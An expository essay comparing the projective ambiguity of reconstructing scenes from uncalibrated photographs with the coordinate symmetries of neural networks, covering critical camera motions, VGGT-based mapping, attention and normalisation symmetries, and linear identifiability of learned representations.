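The equations can also be redundant, however many photographs there are. Suppose a camera with constant but unknown settings moves without turning, so that its matrices are K[I | 0], K[I | −t] and so on for other positions t. If an affine transformation replaces every scene point X with AX, the first camera becomes KA⁻¹[I | 0] and the second becomes KA⁻¹[I | −At]. Both contain the same matrix KA⁻¹, which can be split into a calibration matrix and a rotation. The distorted scene is therefore also consistent with a camera whose settings never change, and more photographs taken this way would not reveal the distortion.

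Kahl and colleagues call a motion critical if some other reconstruction, not related to the true one by a similarity, satisfies all the same constraints on the camera settings. Each such reconstruction corresponds to a "false absolute conic", which gives wrong angles but is consistent with every photograph. Pollefeys (2000), in *Critical motion sequences*, lists the main cases for constant but unknown settings and the ambiguity that remains beyond a similarity.

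| Camera movement | What remains unknown | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | An affine distortion | 5 |
| Turning on the spot | The position of the plane at infinity | 3 |
| Orbiting around an axis | A projective distortion along the axis | 2 |
| Moving and turning within one plane | The scale perpendicular to the plane | 1 |

A robot with a fixed camera driving around a level floor is an example of the last case. Its map may be too tall or too squat, and driving further on the same floor will not correct it. In the second case, if every photograph comes from the origin, every camera has the form [M | 0]. Changing only the last row of H does not affect such a camera, so photographs from a single viewpoint contain no information about depth.

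Very few camera motions are critical if all the settings are known, but every motion is critical if none of the settings is known or constant. Kahl and colleagues also worked out the case in which only the focal lengths are unknown and may vary. A motion is then critical if the camera always points the same way (though it may roll about its viewing axis), if it occupies at most two positions, or if it follows certain forward-looking paths along an ellipse or hyperbola. Requiring the scene to be in front of every camera removes many of the alternative solutions, but not all.

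Many common constraints on the calibration matrix K define groups, which simplifies the analysis. For example, the product of two calibration matrices with zero skew also has zero skew, and so does the inverse of one. Whenever the permitted matrices form a group, the values of the settings don't affect whether a motion is critical, so Kahl and colleagues could treat every camera as if K were the identity.

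Exactly critical motions are rare with a hand-held camera, but nearly critical ones are common and magnify small measurement errors. In *Shape Ambiguities in Structure from Motion*, Szeliski and Kang (1996) measured how weakly the images constrain each possible distortion. Their results suggest that an accurate metric reconstruction needs at least three photographs and a large amount of rotation. For orthographic cameras, in which distant objects do not look smaller, they found that a shallow object that turns a lot can look much like a deep one that turns a little. Even many photographs did not resolve this ambiguity unless the rotation was large.

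### Why the size stays unknown

Scaling the scene and the camera positions by a factor k turns a point X into kX and a camera position t into kt. The image is then KR(kX − kt), which is k times KR(X − t) and represents the same image point. Calibrating the camera cannot reveal the scale, because K is the same in both cases. Pollefeys notes that film-makers rely on this ambiguity when they use scale models.

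A single known length in the scene would fix the scale of the reconstruction, and so would a measured distance between two camera positions. Other sensors can also help, such as a phone's accelerometer, which measures in metres per second squared, or satellite positioning, which gives distances in metres.

### Do learned systems escape the ambiguity?

Neural networks can produce a 3D model without explicitly solving any of these equations. DUSt3R takes two photographs from uncalibrated cameras and outputs a 3D position for every pixel. VGGT takes many photographs at once and also outputs depths and the cameras' positions and internal settings. The resulting 3D models often have square corners and sensible proportions, which might suggest that the projective ambiguity no longer matters.

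Photographs remain projectively ambiguous even when a neural network reconstructs the scene. When the same photographs fit both a scene and a distorted version of it, the network gives a single answer, which can be right for at most one of the two. Its answer depends on a prior learned in training about what scenes usually look like. This prior is the same kind of information as knowing that railway rails are parallel, except that nobody has written down what the network assumes or when those assumptions fail.

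Maggio, Lim and Carlone (2025) encountered the ambiguity in *VGGT-SLAM* while trying to map long videos. VGGT can process only about 60 frames at a time on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so they divided each video into batches, had VGGT build a partial map, or submap, from each one, and joined neighbouring submaps through a shared frame. If each submap were correct up to a similarity, they could be joined using only a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. This often worked, but in some scenes, especially when the camera had moved little between frames, the submaps did not fit until they were aligned with a full 15-parameter transformation.

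Maggio and colleagues illustrate the failure with an apartment and a set of office cubicles. To make the effect clear, they switched off the usual requirement for movement between frames. They attribute the failure to the projective ambiguity, which returns when the learned expectations are unreliable. That explanation is plausible, but the improved fit does not prove it, because a transformation with 15 adjustable numbers can also absorb part of an error unrelated to projective geometry.

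Their benchmark results are less clear-cut. On the TUM dataset of indoor videos, the average error in camera position was 0.053 metres with the 15-parameter alignment and 0.074 metres with the 7-parameter alignment. Most of that difference comes from two of the nine videos, and the 7-parameter alignment was slightly better on three of the others. On the 7-Scenes dataset, both alignments had an average error of 0.067 metres.

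The same tables suggest more directly that a learned prior does not replace calibration. MASt3R-SLAM, a mapping system built on a successor to DUSt3R, had an average error of 0.060 metres on TUM without the camera's settings and 0.030 metres with them.

### The cost of too much freedom

Every pixel in the shared frame has a 3D position in both submaps, so the 15-parameter method has many pairs of points to fit. In principle, five pairs determine H, just as five ground control points do. But if the shared frame shows only a flat floor or a wall, all the points lie on one plane and determine just 11 of the 15 parameters. The other four can take any value without affecting the fit, and they distort everything that is not on the plane. One of the TUM videos contains several frames of bare floor, and the reconstruction diverged there.

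The extra freedom also causes drift, in which small errors accumulate from one submap to the next. An error in the last row of H is particularly harmful because its effect grows with distance. If an entry that should be zero is 0.01 per metre, a point one metre away moves by about a centimetre, but a point 100 metres away ends up at 50 metres. The system can correct drift at a loop closure, when the camera returns to a place it has already seen. Maggio and Carlone (2026) report in *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* that the map can become severely warped before a loop closure, and that the correction does not always fix it.

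Their new system removes most of the freedom by using a fact that the earlier one did not. The frame shared by two submaps is a single photograph, so it must have one camera position, one orientation and one set of internal settings. VGGT may estimate those settings differently in the two submaps, giving K₁ and K₂. Multiplying the second submap's points by K₁⁻¹K₂ makes the calibrations agree. Only the relative scale is then unknown, and the system estimates it as the median ratio between corresponding distances in the two submaps. A flat wall no longer causes a problem, because a single scale factor is easy to estimate from points on a plane.

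This constraint resembles the assumption in self-calibration that the settings are constant but unknown, and it has a similar limit. Maggio and Carlone stress that they do not know the true settings, only that the two estimates must be equal. If VGGT's estimate of the focal length is wrong, the submaps can agree and still share the error.

The new system had about 23 percent less pose error on TUM than its predecessor. Some of that improvement may come from two other changes: Maggio and Carlone also let the system correct individual frames within a submap, and they used one of VGGT's internal layers to check possible loop closures, which allowed more of them. Even so, the drift and the failures on flat scenes show that a more general transformation is not necessarily safer, because when a prior is usually right, allowing for every way it could be wrong can introduce more error than the prior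 itself.

Designers of similar systems still disagree about how much freedom to allow when aligning the pieces of a reconstruction. ViSTA-SLAM joins its pieces with similarity transformations, while TALO warps them smoothly using a sparse set of control points, which allows distortions that no 4×4 matrix could produce.

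## Which changes of coordinates leave a neural network's output unchanged?

A camera matrix can absorb any projective distortion of the scene, leaving the photographs unchanged. In a neural network, an activation usually passes through many steps before it affects the output. Some of these steps are not matrix multiplications, and each can absorb only certain changes of coordinates. Cain writes that representations are "defined only up to invertible linear transformations", which would make the ambiguity GL(d). This is true at a linear readout, where the only remaining step is to multiply the activation by a matrix. Elsewhere, the only changes that leave the output unchanged may be reorderings of the coordinates.

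### Linear layers, ReLU and tanh

Suppose a small network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a function to each of the d resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. Without the function, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ would leave the output unchanged for any invertible d×d matrix G, so the ambiguity would be all of GL(d), the group of such matrices.

Now let the function be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let G be the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Consider two inputs for which W₁x is (0, 1) and (−1, 1). ReLU turns both into (0, 1), so the network gives both the same output. After the rotation, W₁x becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1.4, 0.2), and ReLU gives (0, 0.8) and (0, 0.2). Whatever new W₂ we choose, the output for the first input is four times the output for the second. The two can be equal only if both are zero, so no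 new W₂ can reproduce the original outputs unless the second neuron had no effect on them.

The changes of coordinates that preserve the output are permutations combined with positive rescaling. A ReLU neuron's output has a crease where its input crosses zero. In the original network the creases lie along the lines where one coordinate of W₁x is zero, and no choice of W₂ can move them. Each row of G can therefore have only one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive. W₂ can cancel any positive factor. For example, ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), so the matching column of W₂ is divided by 3.

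With tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the permitted changes are signed permutations, which reorder the hidden units and may flip their signs. W₂ can undo a sign flip because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but it cannot undo a rescaling because tanh(3z), for example, is not a multiple of tanh(z).

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the groups of parameter changes that preserve the output of common types of layer, and ask when no other changes do so. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, the only such changes are signed permutations of the hidden neurons. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which are not permutations or rescalings. For example, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x both when a = b = 0 and when a = 0 and b = −1, but no rescaling turns one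 setting into the other. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite suggest that hidden symmetries are less likely in wide networks and more likely in deep ones.

The general statement about GL(d) is too broad. Cain's proof assumes that the next layer is linear, and the experiments changed only the activations entering a final linear classifier. If the layer before the classifier ends in ReLU, it can't produce most of the transformed activations, because they contain negative numbers. The network would need to apply the matrix as an extra step. Cain's result therefore shows that a linear classifier works equally well in any coordinates, but not that every choice of coordinates corresponds to a network with the same architecture.

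### Inside an attention head

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately.

An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector x by three matrices to get a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The dot products of one token's query with the other tokens' keys determine how much weight each of those tokens' values gets in an average. A fourth matrix, W_O, multiplies this average, and the result is added to the residual stream. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, each query, key and value typically has 128 dimensions.

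The queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so we can multiply every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the inverse of Mᵀ without changing the output. A second invertible matrix cancels in the same way between W_V and W_O, because averaging is linear. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this freedom is continuous because attention applies no function to these coordinates one by one, the way ReLU does in an MLP. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V stay the same under these changes. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations of the queries and keys because it applies the same matrix to both.

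Reordering the heads also leaves the output unchanged, since their results are added together. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem, which proves that two attention layers computing the same function can differ only by these invertible maps and a reordering of the heads. The theorem requires that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same product W_QᵀW_K. Almost all weights meet these conditions. According to *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, a model with 110 million parameters has over 1.1 million redundant dimensions of this kind.

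Many current models allow fewer changes of coordinates because they use rotary position encoding. This encoding divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes q · Rk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens, so M cancels only if it commutes with every such R.

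Suppose M doubles the first coordinate of a query, so the matching change halves the first coordinate of a key. For q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), the plain dot product is 0 before and after the change. But if rotary encoding applies a quarter turn R that takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), the score q · Rk goes from 1 to 2. The matrices that commute with R, and so preserve the score, rotate each pair of coordinates and scale it by a single factor. That leaves two parameters for each of 64 pairs, so the query-key freedom in a head falls from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128. Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains. The value-output freedom keeps all 16,384 dimensions, because rotary encoding is not applied to the values.

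Some models also save memory by sharing one set of keys among a group of heads. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows that the query-key coordinates can then be changed independently for each group, rather than for each head. In a layer with 32 heads in 8 groups, rotary encoding and key sharing together reduce this freedom from 524,288 dimensions to 1,024.

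Angles between queries can be arbitrary even in 128 dimensions, because different pairs of coordinates can be scaled by different factors. Yao and colleagues stress that this rescaling does not change the residual stream. A claim about angles may therefore be meaningful at only some points in a transformer.

The MLPs have little freedom of their own. Their neurons usually apply smooth relatives of ReLU, for which rescaling no longer works, so we can only reorder them. Many newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply each neuron's nonlinear output by a second, purely linear one. We can rescale the linear part by any nonzero number, including a negative one, if the next matrix compensates. (Whether individual neurons represent anything meaningful is a separate question.)

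### Rotating the residual stream

A change of coordinates in the residual stream affects every layer at once. If the layers used only matrices, any G in GL(d) would leave the output unchanged, because the matrices that write to the stream could absorb G and those that read from it could absorb G⁻¹. But transformers also normalise the stream before reading it. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent language models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain.

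Rotating the vector does not change its size, so dividing by that size still gives the right result. Stretching one coordinate changes the size of some vectors more than others, and no later matrix can correct for that. Scaling the whole stream by one positive factor does not change the output, because the division removes the factor.

The gains are more of an obstacle. Suppose there are two coordinates, with gains 1 and 3, and we rotate the stream by 45 degrees. In the new coordinates, applying the gains means multiplying by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). RMSNorm stores only one gain per coordinate, so it can't represent the off-diagonal entries.

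Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a way around this. We can merge the gains into the matrix that follows them, leaving only the division, which commutes with every rotation. The ambiguity is then O(d), together with the overall scale. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. We can convert it to the same form by changing the weights so that every layer outputs vectors whose coordinates average to zero.

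### What remains when the gains stay explicit

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that, without merging the gains, the only rotations and reflections that leave an RMSNorm network's output unchanged are signed permutations, provided no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network. Coordinates that did share all their gains could be rotated among themselves. In five public models, Sweeney found as many as 345 coordinates with the same gain in a single normalisation step, but no two coordinates had the same gain in every step.

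LayerNorm allows fewer changes of coordinates because it subtracts the average of the coordinates. For example, subtracting the average from (1, 2, 3) gives (−1, 0, 1), so if we flip the sign of the third coordinate first, the result should be (−1, 0, −1). But the average of (1, 2, −3) is zero, so subtracting it leaves the vector unchanged. Flipping every sign together does work, so LayerNorm models allow permutations combined with a single sign shared by all coordinates.

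These results are compatible with the O(d) result. Merging the gains changes how the weights are stored but not what the network computes, and a rotated network generally cannot be written back in the original format. Keeping the gains separate is similar to requiring a camera's pixels to have square corners, because both exclude alternatives that would otherwise explain the same data. Sweeney claims to have found only the rotations and reflections that one can apply to the whole stream, not every pair of weight settings that compute the same function.

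To check the algebra, Sweeney applied random changes of the permitted kind to seven models and compared their output scores before and after.

| Model | Normalisation | Change applied | Largest change in an output score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 74 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 128 |
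| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 86 |
| T5-small | T5's version of RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 76 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | Permutation | 23 |
| ViT-B/16 (images) | LayerNorm | Permutation | 4 |

Differences this small are rounding errors. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the scores changed by as much as 105.8.

Signs matter in practice when someone moves a component from one model to another. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of weight changes, to help Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews. The adapter raised accuracy from 0.525 to 0.945. Sweeney then applied a known signed permutation to the model and converted the adapter to the new coordinates. With the correct signs, accuracy was 0.944, a difference of one example out of 872. With the correct permutation but the signs ignored, accuracy was 0.523, so the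 adapter no longer helped. Leaving the adapter in its old coordinates gave 0.622.

Ignoring the signs does so much damage because it reverses about half of the coordinates. The expected squared error is twice the squared size of the adapter's changes, the same as for an unrelated adapter of equal size. A similar problem affects software that matches coordinates by highest correlation, since a flipped coordinate has a strongly negative correlation with its true partner. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, matching by highest correlation found about half of the correct matches, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation found all of them.

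### Models that nobody relabelled

The two models in these tests are built to compute the same function. There may be no exact change of coordinates between two models from ordinary training, because they are not built to compute the same function.

Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its coordinates. When Sweeney compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2 percent of the coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number in the other model. In several other families, all of them did. These matches were enough to identify a model's parent. Every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its counterpart in the mathematics model it came from, but only 0.2 percent matched their counterparts in the older Qwen2-1.5B.

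Matching was much weaker between models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps from the activations of Qwen2-1.5B to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on new text. The best signed permutation had an R² of −0.72, which is worse than always predicting the mean. A rotation reached 0.15 and an unrestricted linear map reached 0.47. The rotation score may be too low, because Sweeney first rescaled each coordinate to the same spread, which would distort even an exact rotation.

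Only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the coordinates had a consistent partner across different kinds of text. For ten such pairs with opposite signs in the smaller Qwen models, Sweeney pushed one coordinate in each model and compared the effects on the output. The average correlation was 0.185 with the fitted signs and −0.010 without them, so the signs carry information, but even these pairs have only loosely similar effects. About half of the signs in a fitted map are negative, but Sweeney got the same proportion after shuffling the data, so it is not evidence of a real match.

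Li and Shen were more successful at combining independently trained models. They used rotations and the freedom inside the attention heads, and adjusted both models so that their weighted averages would perform well. For a large image classifier, every average along the path between the two models was more than 69 percent accurate on the ImageNet test. This does not show that the models' activations match, since two models can average well without representing each input in the same way.

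### How large is the ambiguity?

The projective ambiguity has 15 degrees of freedom for any scene, but the ambiguity of an activation grows with the square of its dimension d. GL(d) has d² degrees of freedom and O(d) has d(d − 1)/2. For the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, these formulas give about 16.8 million and 8.4 million.

| What we want to recover | Remaining ambiguity | Continuous degrees of freedom |
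|---|---|---|
| A scene from uncalibrated photographs | Projective transformation | 15 |
| A 4,096-dimensional activation at a linear readout | GL(4096) | 16,777,216 |
| A residual stream with gains merged, apart from its scale | O(4096) | 8,386,560 |
| A residual stream with RMSNorm gains kept separate | Signed permutation | 0 |

The last row still allows 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ × 4096! alternatives, a number with more than 14,000 digits. But they are separate possibilities rather than a continuous range, which makes the right one much easier to find. Five known points were enough for a scene, but determining an unknown matrix in GL(4096) requires 4,096 linearly independent activations, known in both coordinate systems. A rotation or reflection has about half as many degrees of freedom, but 4,095 independent activations still leave two candidates. Without noise, a single activation can determine a signed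 permutation if the activation's entries all have different nonzero sizes, because the permutation can move an entry or flip its sign but can't change its size. Sweeney recovered a known relabelling of TinyLlama's 2,048 coordinates from 22 tokens of text.

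## Do networks trained on the same data learn the same representation up to a linear map?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, the activations of two networks with the same outputs can differ only by an invertible matrix. This result doesn't follow from the algebra of a linear readout alone, and it is a neural network counterpart to the projective reconstruction theorem.

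Their theorem covers networks that compute probabilities in the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the network's last activation for the input x, a list of d numbers. Each possible output y, such as a class label or the next token, has its own output vector g(y), also of length d. The dot product of the two is the score, or logit, of y. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and most image classifiers have this form. Since f can be any function, the two networks may even have different numbers of layers.

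### From equal predictions to a linear map

Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations chooses between cat, dog and fox, whose output vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the numbers simple, we use powers of 2 instead of e in the softmax. If a picture's activation is (1, 2), the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

A second network has the output vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1) and gives the same probabilities as the first for every picture, so we can work out its activation (s, t). Dog is twice as likely as cat, so its score is higher by 1. Their output vectors differ by (1, 1), so s + t = 1. Fox is four times as likely as cat, and their output vectors differ by (0, 1), so t = 2. The activation is therefore (−1, 2). If the first network's activation is (a, b), the same reasoning gives (a − b, b) for the second. The matrix with rows (1, −1)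 and (0, 1) therefore converts the first network's activations into the second's for every picture.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let f and g belong to one network and f′ and g′ to the other. If their probabilities agree, so does the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs y and y₀. The denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))ᵀf′(x).

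We now choose d outputs y for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Let these differences be the columns of a d×d matrix L, and let L′ contain the matching differences from the other network. The d equations combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where the matrix A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ does not depend on x.

If the first network's activations span all d dimensions, A must also be invertible, because otherwise every f(x) = Af′(x) would lie in a smaller subspace. The differences between output vectors transform by the inverse transpose of A, so the dot products stay the same. The output vectors can also all shift by the same fixed vector, because this changes every score for a given input by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

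### The diversity condition

The proof needs d independent differences, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least d + 1 possible outputs. Language models have enough; GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions. Image classifiers often have too few. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so if the last activation has 512 numbers, at least 503 dimensions have no effect on the predictions.

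The activations can then differ by more than a linear map. Suppose the activations have two dimensions but there are only two labels, with output vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0). The scores depend only on the first coordinate of the activation. Three networks with the same first coordinate would make identical predictions, even if one stored the picture's brightness in the second coordinate, another stored the square of the brightness, and the third stored random numbers.

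The condition can also hold but be of little practical use. The differences (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but an error of 0.01 in one log ratio changes the second coordinate of the recovered activation by 1. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other outputs whose differences are further from dependent, although a network might not have such outputs.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the true log probabilities of the labels are linear in some hidden variables, and that the labels depend on n independent combinations of them. They prove that if the network has at least n dimensions, the part of its best activation that affects the predictions is a linear function of the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best activation is generally a nonlinear function of them. In simulations with n = 8, a nonlinear encoder fitted the probabilities better than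 a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, and both fitted almost perfectly at eight and ten.

Nobody knows whether a language model's few thousand dimensions are enough to reproduce the probabilities of real text. If they aren't, two networks can each fit the data as well as their size allows and still make different predictions, in which case the theorem does not apply to them.

### The early experiments

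Roeder and colleagues tested how well the theoretical result holds for trained networks. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two sets, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The first test satisfied every assumption by design. The inputs were random points in a plane, divided by angle into 18 classes, and the activations had two dimensions. A network of the same architecture generated the labels, so the trained networks could reproduce the correct probabilities. After about 4,000 training steps, the mean correlation between two separately trained networks had risen nearly to its maximum.

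The second test used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each network received a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among several distractors. The activations of separately trained networks became more similar during training, and were also more similar when the networks had more data or more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

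Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The mean correlation between the models' representations approached 1.0 at the last layer. It was lower at three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

The GPT-2 result is suggestive but does not test the theorem directly. The theorem assumes that the models have the same number of dimensions and produce the same probabilities. The four GPT-2 models have different numbers of dimensions, and their probabilities differ because larger models predict text better. Roeder and colleagues also reduced each set of activations to between 16 and 768 of its most variable directions before comparing them, which removes noise but can also remove real differences in the less variable directions.

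### Models of different sizes

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models with different numbers of dimensions and to models that fail the diversity condition. It starts from the fact that part of an activation may have no effect on any dot product. For example, if the output vectors differ only within a plane, a three-dimensional activation can move at right angles to the plane without changing the predictions. Similarly, a difference between output vectors may have a part that is at right angles to every activation.

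Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions left after removing both kinds of irrelevant part. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when they have the same effective complexity and suitably matched invertible linear maps relate one model's remaining activations and output vectors to the other's. A three-dimensional model can therefore be equivalent to a two-dimensional one. The irrelevant parts can differ in any way, as the brightness did.

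This result helps to explain which linear patterns we should expect to find in every language model. In many models, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Since the dot product with such a difference is a log ratio of probabilities, the differences are parallel (ignoring irrelevant parts) exactly when

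log (p(easy) / p(easiest)) = β log (p(lucky) / p(luckiest))

in every context, for some fixed nonzero β. This is a statement about the model's predictions, so it is true of every model that makes the same predictions or of none of them.

Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for questions about a text. Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text and give both to a model. The activation at the end of the question determines the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In some models, the relevant part of this activation is a linear function, plus a constant, of the activation for the text alone. A linear classifier can then predict the model's answer from that earlier activation. If one model has this property, so does every equivalent model, as long as the property depends only on parts of the activation that affect the predictions.

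Researchers often see parallel lines when they plot whole activations or output vectors, including any irrelevant parts. This is puzzling because equivalent models could have distortions in those parts large enough to hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in practice. Perhaps the diversity condition happens to hold, or perhaps the training method or architecture favours some equivalent models over others.

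### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

These theorems all assume that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models never do. We might still hope that nearly equal probabilities imply a nearly linear relationship between the models' activations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can be close by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having representations that are close to linearly related. The KL divergence is the average of log (p(y|x) / p′(y|x)), with outputs y drawn from the first model's probabilities p, and it is zero when the models agree exactly. Outputs with very low probability under the first model usually contribute almost nothing to this average, but the proof of linear identifiability relies on their log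 ratios as much as on any others.

A small version of their construction has four labels in a plane. In the first model, the output vectors of cat, dog, fox and owl have length ρ and point north, east, south and west, respectively. The activation for a picture of each animal has length 1 and points the same way as the correct label's output vector. The second model is the same, except that the output vectors of dog and fox are swapped, and so are the activations for their pictures.

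No matrix converts one set of activations into the other. In the first model, the activations for cat and fox are opposite, so their sum is zero and would still be zero after any linear map. In the second, they point north and east, so their sum is not zero. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 for every value of ρ. But as ρ increases, both models assign more probability to the correct label, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

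| Length ρ of the output vectors | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Odds of dog against fox for a picture of a cat, first model | The same odds, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 7 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 148 to 1 | 1 to 148 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 22,026 to 1 | 1 to 22,026 |

The models increasingly differ in which wrong answer they rate as more likely, but this difference adds little to the KL divergence. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also showed that if each input has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without having similar activations.

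Ordinary training can produce networks that have almost the same loss but whose representations are not close to linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two-dimensional activations, so the clusters for the ten classes had to fit into a plane. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

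This result resembles the construction, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, nearly as large as the test loss, so their predictions were not close. The experiment shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly identical predictions can. It also used only two dimensions, far fewer than a practical classifier would.

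### Measures that count unlikely answers

Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance between models that does control the similarity of their representations. For each label in each model, they divide the log probability by a measure of how much the log ratio of the label's probability to a reference label's varies between inputs. They then calculate the standard deviation, over all inputs, of the difference between the two models' results. They repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and labels swapped. The distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations, so even a label with a tiny probability can make it large.

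If this distance is at most ε, the measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.0001.

Wider networks learned more similar representations in a synthetic test. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane by their angle, and kept those with an accuracy above 90 percent. As the width increased, the distance between models and the dissimilarity of their representations both fell on average and varied less between pairs. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues found for larger networks, though neither result explains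 why width helps.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the logit distance. This is the root-mean-square difference between two models' lists of scores, after shifting each list to average zero. In the four-animal example it equals ρ√2, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, as long as the scores vary enough in every direction that the activations can produce.

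If every probability is at least some minimum τ, a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance, but the guarantee is very weak. The squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The difference between the two measures matters in practice for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise 33 kinds of bird from ten-dimensional activations. A linear classifier also had to be able to predict attributes such as crest colour from these activations. They then trained some students by minimising the KL divergence and others by matching the teacher's scores.

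| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute differences in scores | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared differences in scores | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would get about 3 percent of the attributes right, so the student that minimised KL divergence had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes, even though it classified birds as well as its teacher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others.

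Slow or incomplete training may explain part of the gap, with the choice of measure explaining the rest. On the bird images, the students that matched scores reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students had evidently not reached the best solution available to them. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the comparison on language models.

### Compared with the projective theorem

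The theorems for photographs and for networks have a similar structure. Both first eliminate an unknown quantity, which is the depth of a scene point for photographs and the denominator of the probabilities for networks. Both then need enough independent linear equations.

| | Photographs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
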